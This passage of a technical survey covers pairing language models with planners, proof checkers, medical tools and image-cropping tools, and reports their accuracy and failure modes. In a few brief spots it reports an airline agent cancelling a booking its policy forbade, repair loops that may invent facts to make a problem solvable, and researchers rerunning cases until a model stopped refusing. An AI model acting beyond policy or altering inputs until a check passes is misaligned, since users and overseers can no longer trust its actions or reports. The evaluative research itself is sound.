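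The remaining three files are well formed, but each contains an error of meaning, so it states a different problem from the user's. Leaving out (clear green) at least causes a visible failure. PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, and in this domain no action can clear a block that has nothing on it, so the red block can never be placed on the green one. However, "no plan" is also the correct reply to a task that really is impossible.

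The last two changes produce silent errors, because every action in the returned plan obeys the rules and the final state meets the stated goal. A model could easily omit (on blue red) from the goal, since the blue block starts on the red one and the condition seems unnecessary.

The errors that produce no warning are partly predictable. Every condition in this domain requires some fact to be true, so leaving a fact out of the starting state can only remove plans. Inventing a starting fact or dropping part of the goal makes the problem easier, and the program then returns a plan with no warning.

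### Letting a vision model write the starting facts

When the blocks are in a photograph, the system must first turn the picture into facts. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) uses a vision-language model for this. The model first lists the objects in the picture and their types. Software then limits what the model can write next, so that a relation such as "on" can connect only listed objects of the right type. This prevents syntax errors rather than catching them afterward. In a separate step, the model turns the user's goal into relations of the same kind. Instead of a domain file, SYMBOLIZER uses a simulator to compute which states can follow from the current one. A search program then explores these states, preferring those that satisfy more of the goal.

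For comparison, a vision-language model received the same picture, the goal and a description of the domain, and wrote the whole plan itself in one pass. Some of the tasks were Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which a player moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

| Tasks | Model writes the facts, program searches | Model writes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, flat drawings | 95% | 40% |
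| Hanoi, flat drawings | 100% | 40% |
| Hanoi with coloured disks | 100% | 12% |
| Blocks, 3D images | 100% | 44% |
| Hanoi, 3D images | 70% | 20% |
| Kitchen | 60% | 40% |

Letting the vision-language model also guide the search changed only one of the six results, from 95% to 100%, so the model's useful contribution was reading the picture.

SYMBOLIZER ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a low-cost model, and its lead shrinks against stronger models. Azirar and colleagues tested it on ViPlan, a published set of visual planning tasks, and compared it with the best result on each kind of task from more than 20 models, including GPT-5.2. SYMBOLIZER led by 76% to 48% on the hardest block problems, 88% to 52% on household tasks of medium difficulty, and 40% to 36% on the hardest household tasks. It only tied on the easiest problems of both kinds.

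A model may translate some parts of a problem much more accurately than others. In a test on real photographs of Hanoi puzzles, with a correct domain file and a conventional search, Azirar and colleagues scored each part of the translated statement from 0 to 1, deducting for missing or invented facts. The low-cost model scored 0.999 for objects and 0.973 for relations but 0.586 for goals, and the search solved only 20% of the problems. A typical goal was to move all the disks to the rightmost peg, but the model translated goals from the text alone, without the picture that shows which peg is on the right.

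### Which part of the statement fails

The language model need not write the whole problem statement. *UniPlan* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot planner on a map of a real indoor space with 18 doors, 31 places such as tables and counters, and more than 100 objects. People contributed 50 tasks, such as washing the cloth on the couch and hanging it on the drying rack. GPT-5.2 selects the relevant places from short captions, then looks at photographs of only those places and writes down the objects, their condition and the goal. Ordinary code writes the rest: where the robot is, what its hands hold, which places connect, how far apart they are and which doors are in the way. Fast Downward then finds the plan.

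UniPlan succeeded on 82% to 85.5% of tasks, depending on whether the robot had one arm or two and whether doors were closed. When GPT-5.2 planned directly from the same reduced map and photographs, it succeeded on 17.5% to 40.5%. Ye and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning in every system to keep responses fast, which probably hurt direct planning most, since that approach relies most on the model's reasoning.

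A solver did not help when the formal problem statement was poor. DELTA, a rival system, also used Fast Downward, but its language model selected the rules and wrote the whole problem from a text description of the rooms. It succeeded on 18.5% to 26.5% of tasks, worse than direct planning in three of the four settings. Ye and colleagues found the same weakness when UniPlan's own model had to write the map facts that code normally supplies. With closed doors, success fell from about 85% to 31%.

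UniPlan as designed still failed in about 16% of runs.

| Cause | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| The model found the objects but misstated their condition, for example by omitting a fact | 7.5% |
| The model missed an object or mistook how two objects relate | 3.7% |
| The system did not retrieve every place that the task needed | 3.1% |
| The model misunderstood the instruction | 2.0% |

None of the listed failures is attributed to the planner's search. Those in the largest group mostly left Fast Downward with an unsolvable problem, so a robot could at least detect the failure and look again. A misunderstood instruction is more likely to produce a valid plan for something the user didn't ask for.

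*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) found the remaining errors in much the same place. Its agent explores a simulated home, records the relevant facts and then plans under PDDL rules that block any action whose conditions don't hold. Across three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, about 2.3% of tasks in one simulator and 4.5% in another failed because the agent recorded the scene wrongly, for example when a fork blended into the tabletop. Only 1.0% of tasks in the second simulator, and none in the first, failed after the agent had a usable record. However, the tests took each goal from the benchmark's symbolic notes, so the model could not mistranslate it.

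*TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate both the goal and the rules of a text-only simulated home, with Python instead of PDDL. GPT-4.1 writes a function for each type of action, stating when the action is possible and what it changes. A smaller model turns each instruction into a list of relations that must hold at the end. Once exploration has located the objects, a search program looks for a plan and gives up after 500 steps. Xu and colleagues replaced the model-written parts with correct versions, one at a time.

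| Goal | Rules | Search limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Written by the model | 500 steps | 80.0% |
| True | Written by the model | 500 steps | 82.0% |
| True | True | 500 steps | 92.5% |
| True | True | None | 100.0% |

Correct goals added 2.0 points and correct rules another 10.5. The last 7.5 points needed only more searching.

Only 4% of the goals were faulty. For "Move bag-514 so it sits on shoe_rack-512", the model wrote the relation "sitting on", which in this simulator applies only to a person on a seat. Another instruction was to grab two things and make sure that both were inside a third. The model wrote a goal in which the agent was holding both things while they were inside the third, which no final state can satisfy.

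GPT-4.1's functions were right in most cases but missed some edge cases. They let an agent open a door with both hands full, open a dishwasher in mid-cycle, and switch on an unplugged appliance. Plans that rely on such gaps are valid under the written rules but fail in the home. Because all the tasks share the same functions, each gap can spoil many plans, and correcting it once fixes them all. It therefore makes sense for a person to check the rules before they are used, which is practical for a file with a dozen actions but not for a new problem file on every request.

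### A corridor the model cannot count

The formal statement of a problem may be wrong even when the rules are correct and the puzzle is trivial. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them, so the only solution is to keep walking in one direction. The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares in steps of 5, with each length in four orientations, for 80 maps in total. The models received each map as rows of typed characters.

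Three reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B) first had to write out the moves without help. All three did worse as the corridors grew, and performance fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Many failures came from losing count of the squares. In some, the player ended on the goal square as if it had walked through the box. On long corridors the models often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

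Monti and colleagues then gave GPT-5-mini a PDDL domain file that people had written and verified, a program to check its problem files, and a solver. The other models they tried could not use these tools reliably. The solver ruled out plans that involved walking through boxes. Accuracy fell more slowly with length, but the improvement was modest. Vertical corridors were harder than horizontal ones.

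Only 7 of the 320 runs hit a syntax error. In most of the other failures, the problem file was well formed but described the corridor incorrectly. If the model writes 47 squares for a corridor of 50, the solver returns a correct plan for 47 and the box stops three squares short. The solver took over the planning, which was easy here, but the model still had to count the squares, which was the hard part. A few lines of ordinary code could read the map and write every square into the file correctly, as UniPlan's code does for rooms and doors.

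### Repairing the statement with the solver's messages

One way to repair a faulty translation is to send the solver's error messages back to the model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. A checking program parses the model's problem file, and Fast Downward tries to solve it. If either step fails, the model receives the diagnosis and edits the file, up to five times. In one delivery problem, the model correctly declared the package, truck, starting point and destination but left out the connection between two places. The file parsed, but the truck could not move, and the diagnosis led the model to add the missing connection.

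Jiang and colleagues tested the loop on 1,000 problems from 13 domains, using models that they had first trained on examples of correct files.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Files that parse | Parsed files that have a solution | Result agrees with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.3% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Trained | 85.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Trained, with the repair loop | 84.9% | 80.7% | 81.2% |

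Before training, three quarters of the files parsed, but fewer than one in ten of those had a solution, so correct syntax is very weak evidence that a file is otherwise correct. Training produced nearly all of the improvement, and the loop added about one point. The loop helped one other model, gpt-oss-20B, more. Training lowered that model's agreement with the reference from 38.3% to 30.5%, and the loop raised it to 38.4%.

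The loop stops as soon as the problem has a solution, even if the translation is wrong. In the block example, it would restore the missing (clear green) but not the missing goal, because the planning program returns a plan even without that goal. The loop could also introduce an error if a road really is closed, because a model instructed to make the problem solvable may add the road. Jiang and colleagues could not have detected this in their tests, because they kept only problems that have a solution.

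Azirar and colleagues saw signs of it in ViLaIn, an older system that reads pictures through a chain of vision models and retries when the planning program fails. When they ran ViLaIn on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, two retries raised the share of solved block problems in one collection from 37% to 79%. The score for stated relations rose only from 0.58 to 0.62, and the score for goals slipped from 0.96 to 0.94. Unless most of the wrong facts did not matter, some of the new plans solved problems that did not match the photographs. On another set of real photographs, the goal score fell from 1.00 to 0.80. ViLaIn does not process the picture again when it retries, so it has no new evidence about the scene and can only change the text until the planning program finds a plan.

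*Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, by Saraiva and Kirste, checks the problem earlier, while the model is still building it. The model uses tool calls instead of writing a PDDL file. Each call declares an object, a starting fact or a goal, and planning software accepts or rejects it. A call that names an undeclared block, or gives a relation one argument instead of two, fails immediately, and the model can fix that entry without rewriting the rest. The software also returns the current state of the problem after every change, so the model doesn't have to remember it. When the model first asks for a solution, the system makes it compare the problem with the user's request before the search can start.

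Two open models built a statement that exactly matched the reference for 98% to 100% of 2,550 problems about blocks, deliveries and planetary rovers. Some of the rover problems needed more than 350 declarations. The result shows that length alone need not make a model fail if it has reliable bookkeeping, which the models in Monti and colleagues' corridor tests lacked. But the requests came from templates ("I have", "I want"), and people's requests are rarely so orderly. Only the comparison with the user's words could catch a dropped goal, and in that step the model checks its own reading.

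### Olympiad mathematics: from formal engines to ordinary language

The case for formal engines once looked as strong in mathematics as it does in planning. A proof checker such as Lean, the language that Liu and Ran used for word problems, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems built around formal engines on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, searching among possible next steps while Lean checks each one. It had trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Mistranslations do little harm in training, because the result is still a problem to practise on. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs an engine that derives every consequence of a diagram with a language model that suggests extra points and lines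 to draw.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six contest problems and earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof took up to three days on some of its problems, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

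A year later, formal translation was no longer necessary for a better score. At the 2025 contest, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit, and people marked the proofs. Formal methods had also improved. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, solved five of the six problems too and produced proofs that Lean accepted, but it relied on a language model to work out the argument in ordinary language first.

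Cutting out the translation removed a class of interface errors and saved a good deal of labour, since stating a problem in Lean can be tedious and combinatorics problems are often awkward to state at all. But it also removed the guarantee of correctness that formal checking provides. A proof in English can contain a gap that looks like a valid step, so someone has to read it to check.

The proof checker now comes at the end of the process. A model finds an argument in ordinary language, a model or a person rewrites it in Lean, and Lean confirms that each step follows. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle settled a question of Paul Erdős about factorials this way, producing a Lean proof. A mathematician then has to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean has checked the proof.

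Reading the formal statement still matters because Lean will accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem, just as a planning program will return a valid plan for the wrong tower. Erdős's wording of this question was unclear, so people had to settle what he meant before anyone could say that a proof had answered it. A theorem usually has a short statement that an expert can read in minutes, but a household robot's problem file has new facts every time, and often nobody reads it.

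### Problems that still need a solver

Olympiad problems are hard because someone has to find an idea, whereas planning tasks are often hard because they take dozens of easy steps, each of which changes what the next step may do. Strong models have become good at short versions of such tasks. In VirtualHome, one of two simulated homes that Albinhassan and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.0% of tasks by choosing each action directly from its observations. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, a far smaller model, completed 94.5% with PDDL rules and search. In ALFWorld, where successful plans run to as many as 30 actions instead of 8 and objects are harder to find, Gemini completed 50.8% and the small model 90.3%.

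In ALFWorld, planning worked far better with both the rules and the search than with either alone. With a larger Qwen3.5 working from the same recorded facts, planning solved 15.4% of tasks with neither, 32.3% with only the rules, 29.2% with only the search, and 95.5% with both. The rules exclude impossible actions, and the search discards possible actions that don't lead to the goal.

How much a solver helps depends on the subject of the problem as well as its length. Jiang and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model plus the Fast Downward solver with larger models that wrote plans directly. On problems about passengers and aircraft, the best direct planner, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded 98.9% of the time and the solver pipeline 99.0%, so the solver offered almost no advantage. On parcel deliveries, the figures were 56.8% and 78.0%.

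UniPlan's main advantage over the direct planner was that it produced a working plan far more often. On the tasks that both completed, its plans were only about 2.5% to 5.5% shorter. Solvers are also the better choice when a task may be impossible. The language models that Sun and colleagues tested often wrote a plan even when a necessary tool was missing, whereas a planning program with correct facts would have returned none.

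Many everyday tasks need exact rules but no search. In *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, Winikoff examined the records of a simulated test in which the language model Qwen3-Max, acting as an airline's customer-service agent, failed 7 of 50 conversations. In three of them, it misapplied the airline's written policy. In one of these, the customer wanted to cancel a booking that was more than 24 hours old, which the policy forbade. The model compared the dates, ignored the times and cancelled the booking. Winikoff proposes building the rule into the cancellation tool, which could look up the booking time in the airline's database and refuse the request without any translation by the model.

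## A cancer-care agent that combines image models, a calculator and medical databases

Information about a cancer patient comes from scans, tissue slides, genetic reports and treatment guidelines, and no single module can read them all. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 to image models, a calculator and web services. Four clinicians with expertise in oncology graded the agent's advice on 20 simulated patients. Its answers covered 87.2% of the points the team expected in a good answer, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone.

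### What each module needs and returns

| Module | What GPT-4 must supply | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Vision, OpenAI's image-reading model | A scan and a question about it | A written radiology report |
| MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images | A scan and the corners of a box around the tumour | An outline, from which code computes an area |
| Three neural networks that read tissue slides | The patient's identifier and the markers to test | A yes-or-no prediction for each marker, with a probability |
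| Calculator | Two numbers and an operation | The result |
| OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations | A gene and its alteration | Approved and experimental drugs, with the strength of the evidence |
| PubMed and Google | A search query | Medical abstracts or web text |

The slide-reading networks predict mutations in two genes, KRAS and BRAF, that affect which drugs are likely to work. They also predict microsatellite instability, a sign that a tumour cannot repair its DNA properly. Tumours with this fault often respond to immunotherapy.

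GPT-4 decides which of these modules to call and when, but the system searches the last component, a library of about 6,800 medical documents, for every question. GPT-4 breaks the question into up to 12 smaller ones. For each one, software finds the 40 closest passages, ranks them again by meaning and keeps ten. GPT-4 then writes the answer, adds citations, and checks its text against the cited passages once.

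### From two scan dates to a list of drugs

One of the fictional patients, labelled X, is a 33-year-old woman whose bile duct cancer has returned in her liver. Her doctor wants to know whether the tumour has grown since September 2023 and which treatments remain. The case text names two image files, September2023.png and February2024.png, and gives the coordinates of a box around the tumour in each. It also includes a genetic report listing a BRAF V600E mutation, a CD74-ROS1 gene fusion and microsatellite instability.

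1. GPT-4 puts the scans in order by the dates in their file names.
2. It sends each scan to MedSAM with the matching box. The outlines have areas of 133 and 518.
3. It asks the calculator to divide the second area by the first, which gives 3.89, and concludes that the disease has progressed.
4. It queries OncoKB for the two genetic changes. For the BRAF mutation the database returns the drug pair dabrafenib and trametinib, and for the fusion it returns several drugs approved for lung cancer.
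5. It searches Google and PubMed for treatments that suit this cancer with both changes. PubMed returns nothing specific.
6. It calls the slide-reading networks. They agree that BRAF has mutated, but they find no microsatellite instability, which contradicts the genetic report.

The agent recommends discussing dabrafenib and trametinib, lists other options and points out the contradiction. It advises the doctors to resolve it with a further test, because a tumour with microsatellite instability might respond to the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab.

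Step 3 depends on step 1. If GPT-4 had reversed the dates, the calculator would have returned 0.26, and the doctor would have read that the tumour had shrunk by about three quarters. MedSAM handles each scan separately and receives no dates, so it could not have detected the mistake.

### How the clinicians graded the answers

The 20 cases mostly concern cancers of the digestive system. Each combines an invented medical history with one or two slices from real scans, and asks for three or four things. Before seeing any answers, the team listed the tool calls each case required and the treatments or tests a good answer should mention. The four clinicians graded by majority vote, and used the least favourable grade in a tie.

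| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Required calls that GPT-4 made successfully | 56 of 64 |
| Expected points covered by the agent | 95 of 109 |
| Expected points covered by GPT-4 alone | 33 of 109 |
| Questions and instructions that the agent dealt with | 63 of 67 |
| Statements that were correct | 223 of 245 |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 |

GPT-4 never made the other 8 required calls. It also made two unnecessary calls, which failed because the data they needed did not exist. When Ferber and colleagues tested 300 combinations of patient age, sex and origin, performance depended mainly on how many tools a case needed, as expected from the chain formula.

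Of the 22 faulty statements, the clinicians judged 16 wrong but harmless and 6 potentially harmful. For example, in one of the first eleven cases, which the team ran in March 2024, a patient's blood pressure had risen on the drug bevacizumab, and the agent suggested that she might switch to aflibercept or ramucirumab. Three of the four clinicians objected. Both drugs act on the same growth pathway as bevacizumab and can also raise blood pressure.

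The clinicians' approval isn't fully reliable either. The same answer called her a candidate for "continued" anti-EGFR therapy, and all four clinicians marked that statement correct, although her listed treatment included no drug of that type.

Another transcript shows a planner reading too much into a module's result. A laboratory had found no KRAS mutation in the patient's tumour. Months later, the slide-reading network estimated the probability of a mutation at 0.52 and labelled the tumour "mutated". GPT-4 concluded that the tumour had become resistant to the drug panitumumab and advised against continuing it. For a different patient, the network returned a probability of 0.48 and the label "wild type", meaning no mutation, and GPT-4 treated the mutation as absent. Both estimates were close to chance. VisProg discarded such probabilities before the next step, but here GPT-4 received them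 and still mostly followed the label.

The citations were the weakest part. While 194 supported their statements, 59 were irrelevant and 4 contradicted them. Ferber and colleagues present citations as a way for doctors to check the advice quickly, but about one in four didn't help.

Ferber and colleagues also gave the 20 cases to two open models, Meta's Llama-3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Both received a slightly shortened prompt and the same modules.

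| Planner | Required calls that worked | Required calls that failed | Required calls never made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 27 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 32 | 27 |

In most failed calls, the model picked the right module but left out arguments or got them wrong, and the program crashed. Llama-3 also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed. Some were calculations on meaningless numbers, and others used MedSAM to outline tumours at locations the model had made up. Mixtral's main fault was often ignoring the tools. All three models are old, and newer ones write calls far more reliably. But the modules were identical in all three rows, so the comparison still shows how much the results depend on the planner.

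### What the 57-point gain includes

Of the 109 points, the agent missed 14 and covered 62 more than GPT-4 alone. These published totals imply that the agent missed between 0 and 14 points that GPT-4 alone covered, and covered between 62 and 76 that GPT-4 alone missed. Even at the upper limit of harm, access to modules and guidelines helped far more than it hurt on these cases.

It is harder to say whether the modules or the guideline library helped, because the agent had both, GPT-4 alone had neither, and no run had only one. The version of GPT-4 used as the planner also does not accept images. When tested alone, it had to use text that named two image files to say whether a tumour had grown, so it either answered hypothetically or guessed. A vision-language model that received both the text and the scans would have been a fairer end-to-end baseline.

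Several features of the design made the task easier than it would be in a hospital:

- The case text supplied the box around each tumour that MedSAM had to outline. Ordinary radiology reports rarely contain such coordinates. A radiologist had also chosen most of the scan slices in advance, so nobody tested whether the system could find a tumour in a full scan.
- The slide-reading networks had trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, the public collection from which the test slides came. They may have been more accurate here than they would be on a new patient's slide.
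- OpenAI's safeguards sometimes made the model refuse a case, although the team presented all of them as hypothetical. Ferber and colleagues then restarted the run until no refusal occurred. A hospital would count those refusals as failures.
- The team ran each case once, so the results don't show how often the same question would get a different answer.

Ferber and colleagues also converted the tissue slides in advance into the numerical features that the networks need, which saved computing time. This matters less, because GPT-4 would have written the same tool call either way.

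The researchers had no expert outlines to compare with MedSAM's, so they checked whether MedSAM's outlines led GPT-4 to the right conclusion, such as progression or stable disease. They argue that this is closer to what doctors care about, which is true, but the test is lenient because a badly wrong outline can still show growth if a tumour has tripled in area. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025), a review that cites the rise from 30.3% to 87.2% as a striking result, argues that checking only the final answer is not enough for agents that compare scans over time, and that clinicians should examine the intermediate steps too.

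*MTBBench* (2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. It uses real patient data to simulate a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss a patient's case. One part has 390 questions about 26 people with head and neck cancer, based on tissue images, blood tests and surgical records. The other has 183 questions about how the disease of 40 patients developed over time. Models must request the files they want to read. In the first part they can view the images directly, so a model without tools also has access to the evidence.

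Without tools, the best scores were 69.1% on the first set of questions and 67.0% on the second. Adding pathology models, PubMed and a drug database raised scores on individual tasks by up to 9.0% in the first set and 11.2% in the second. Most gains on questions about change over time were modest, and predictions of whether a cancer would return had been close to chance without tools. For many tasks the margin of error was 12 to 14 points, so a gain of a few points could be noise. Scores on blood-test questions also rose, although no tool dealt with blood tests. *MTBBench* attributes this to better context from the richer information in the other files, but the different prompt could have contributed.

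These gains are far smaller than 57 points. The tests aren't directly comparable, because *MTBBench* uses multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while Ferber and colleagues graded free text. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the agent's advantage came from information that GPT-4 on its own did not receive.

A language model with retrieval alone can answer narrower questions accurately. Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, connected a language model to a database of cancer mutations and the treatments that match them. According to Chau (2026), in *Dana‑Farber Researchers Develop AI Assistant to Help Oncologists Navigate Precision Cancer Treatments*, the system correctly answered up to 95% of artificial queries and 93% of queries from practising oncologists. The oncologists already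 knew which mutation the patient had, whereas Ferber and colleagues' agent sometimes had to infer it from a slide.

Other clinical agents have followed. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) cites agents for rare diseases and blood cancers, and *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) cites one in which several language models work together on different cancers. Trials with patients remain scarce. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents published since 2022, and most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient records and small panels of experts. Studies usually report whether the final answer was right, and less often whether the agent chose the right tool or recovered from an error.

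### An area ratio under a rule for diameters

Ferber and colleagues write that GPT-4 was usually expected to calculate the percentage change in tumour size according to RECIST, the standard criteria for judging whether a tumour has responded to treatment. Under the *RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors*, published by the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), a doctor selects up to two tumours per organ, measures the longest diameter of each and adds the diameters together. A fall of at least 30% in this sum is a partial response. EORTC's *The guidelines* defines progression as a rise of at least 20% and at least 5 millimetres above the smallest sum so far, or the appearance of any new tumour.

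The agent also used MedSAM to outline tumours. The paper's methods section describes the result as the tumour's overall surface area, and in the transcripts GPT-4 divides one area by another. For patient G, a man with bowel cancer that had spread to his liver, the ratio was 2.14.

Ferber and colleagues did not make the following calculation, which is a check on the method. If a tumour keeps its shape as it grows, its area rises with the square of its diameter. The diameter ratio is therefore √2.14, or about 1.46, so the tumours grew by 46% in diameter, which RECIST uses, and by 114% in area, which the agent reported. Both figures exceed 20%, so the conclusion would be the same, but it would differ for some smaller changes. The second and third rows use made-up ratios.

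| Area ratio | Diameter ratio, same shape | Correct category by percentage | Category if the planner applies the percentages to the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.14 (patient G) | 1.46 | Progression | Progression |
| 1.30 | 1.14 | Stable | Progression |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | Stable | Partial response |

The two readings disagree when the area grows by 20% to 44% or shrinks by 30% to 51%. In the first range, a planner that applied the percentages to the area could recommend stopping a drug that is holding the tumour steady. In the second, it could judge a drug effective too soon. Area is a legitimate measure, but the older criteria that used it had their own thresholds. The error would come from combining one measure with the other's thresholds, even if MedSAM and the calculator both worked correctly.

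A second problem is that the areas in the transcripts have no physical scale, so a planner that receives only their ratio cannot apply the 5-millimetre rule. Patient W had a single liver tumour, which the case text describes as about 5 millimetres across. Its area grew from 204 to 367, a factor of 1.80, and GPT-4 reported progressive disease. If the tumour's shape was unchanged, its diameter grew by a factor of 1.34, to about 6.7 millimetres. That increase of 1.7 millimetres is too small to count as progression under RECIST. The stated size may not match the picture, because the history is fictional and the scan is real. The patient's BRAF mutation also gave the agent a separate reason to suggest a different drug.

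Patient G's ratio is also weak because GPT-4 compared the total area of three tumours in November with that of four in February. If the fourth was new, RECIST counts it as progression and no calculation is necessary. But the November report mentioned "multiple" tumours and gave the positions of only three, so the fourth may have been there already. In that case, part of the increase comes from including an extra tumour in February's total. The average area per tumour rose by a factor of 1.60, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.27 in diameter if the tumours were of similar size.

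### Specialised modules or one general model

Ferber and colleagues also argue for modules on grounds other than their test scores. They doubt that one general medical model will match narrow ones at predicting rare mutations or measuring growth to the millimetre. A hospital can replace an outdated guideline in the library, while a general model would need retraining. Regulators in the United States and the European Union tend to approve medical devices for a single purpose, so a model that does everything is hard to approve, but an agent can call devices that are already approved. No single organisation holds enough data for every specialty, but separate groups can each build the module that their data supports. Doctors can also inspect what each module returned.

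The cancer-care agent is still far from ready for clinical practice. Its developers didn't validate MedSAM on the scans they used, and they acknowledge that the individual tools need better testing. In a working system, they would replace their slide-reading networks with a commercial product that has been tested more extensively.

The stronger objection is that validating components separately doesn't test how they pass results to each other. A regulator could approve an outlining model for its outlines and a calculator for its arithmetic, and the combined system could still apply a rule for diameters to an area. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a related failure in a system that split diagnosis among several language models. The version built from the best performer at each step followed guidelines well and kept costs low, but it reached the right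 diagnosis only 67.7% of the time. Systems that used the same model for at least two of the three components did better. One explanation is that the version built from the best performers collected the tests that guidelines recommend, and nobody had checked whether these were the tests its diagnosing model needed. The result may not carry over to image models and databases, because the components were all language models and the study chose each by a single measure. It does support the study's recommendation to test the assembled system against patients' actual diagnoses.

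General models have also become better at specialised medical image tasks. *Precision oncology* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 Vision, after seeing a few examples, classified bowel cancer tissue, identified polyps and detected breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. It came close to networks trained for each task and sometimes beat them. A general model that reads the scan itself calls no tools, so it cannot pass a tool the wrong argument. But it can still misjudge a tumour's size, and it leaves no outline of the tumour for a doctor to inspect.

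A middle option between the two is to train a model to decide when to delegate. Ferber and colleagues point to MedVersa, a system for medical images whose language model learns whether to complete a task itself or pass it to a specialist vision model. The division of labour can also be fixed in advance. Guo and colleagues describe a study of O-RADS, a scoring system for the cancer risk of ovarian masses, in which a language model extracted the relevant features from radiology reports and an ordinary algorithm calculated the score. This was more accurate than leaving the scoring to the model.

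The same approach would suit RECIST. A module given the scale of the scan could measure the longest diameter of each outline in millimetres, compare the same tumours on both dates and return "progression", "stable" or "partial response". GPT-4 would then not have to interpret a ratio, but it would still have to send the right scans in the right order.

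## Zooming, detection and text reading as tools for models that already see

The GPT-4 planner in the cancer-care agent could not see the scans it passed on, and the planners in VisProg and ViperGPT could not see the photographs. Most leading language models now accept images, so a planner can answer a question about a photograph directly or first call a tool that enlarges part of the picture, finds objects or reads text. Because one model can do both, researchers can measure when tools help and when they hurt on the same questions, which the comparisons on GQA did not allow.

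### Why small details get lost

Before a vision-language model processes a large image, software usually shrinks it to a size the model accepts, then cuts it into small squares. A neural network turns each square into roughly one token, so a detail much smaller than a square shares its token with everything else in that square.

Suppose a street sign is 60 pixels wide in a photograph 3,840 pixels wide. If a model accepts images at most 1,280 pixels wide and divides them into 32-pixel squares, the sign shrinks to 20 pixels, less than the width of one square, and its lettering is probably lost. Longer reasoning can't recover the lettering, but a program can crop a region 384 pixels wide around the sign and enlarge it to 1,280 pixels. The sign is then 200 pixels wide and spans about six squares. The program has to crop the original file, because enlarging the shrunken copy wouldn't restore the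 lettering.

The cropping tool that Ma and colleagues studied takes the image's number, a label for the object, and two corners of a box, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. If a sign is three quarters of the way across the photograph and one quarter of the way down, a suitable box runs from (700, 200) to (800, 300). The program returns exactly the region in the box, so errors come from the model, which can misplace the box or misread the enlarged picture. Placing the box is awkward because the model has to choose it from the original view, where the sign is barely visible.

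OpenAI made this method widely available in April 2025 with o3, a reasoning model that crops, enlarges and rotates images while it works on an answer. In Google's version, called agentic vision, Gemini writes Python code that edits the image or measures things in it.

### Four ways a tool can change an answer

Ma and colleagues count failures that the tool fixes as gain and successes that it spoils as harm. They split both by whether the model called the tool, since an answer can change even without a call.

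Let a be the model's accuracy alone. Of the questions it fails alone, suppose it calls the tool on a fraction c and gets a fraction q of those right. On the others it makes no call, but still gets a fraction s right. Of the questions it solves alone, it calls the tool on a fraction d and gets a fraction w of those wrong, and it gets a fraction v of the others wrong without a call. Its accuracy with the tool available is then

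(1 − a)[cq + (1 − c)s] + a[1 − dw − (1 − d)v].

Subtracting a leaves the effect of having the tool:

(1 − a)cq + (1 − a)(1 − c)s − adw − a(1 − d)v.

The four terms are call gain, schema gain, call harm and schema harm, in that order. The earlier example, in which tools raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, could break down like this:

| Out of 100 questions | Model calls the tool | Model makes no call |
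|---|---|---|
| 30 that it fails alone | 20 questions, 11 now right (call gain 11) | 10 questions, 1 now right (schema gain 1) |
| 70 that it solves alone | 30 questions, 5 now wrong (call harm 5) | 40 questions, 2 now wrong (schema harm 2) |

The net effect is 11 + 1 − 5 − 2 = 5 points. Each term is a product of three fractions, any of which can change it. For example, the call gain of 11 points is 30/100 × 20/30 × 11/20. If this gain falls during training, the model may have fewer failures left to repair, call the tool on fewer of them, or succeed less often when it calls. Only the last means that the model has become worse at using the tool.

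The formula is exact for any set of questions, but it does not establish causes. For example, Ma and colleagues treat schema gain as a recovery that happened with the description present, not as an effect of the description alone.

### What training with a cropping tool improved

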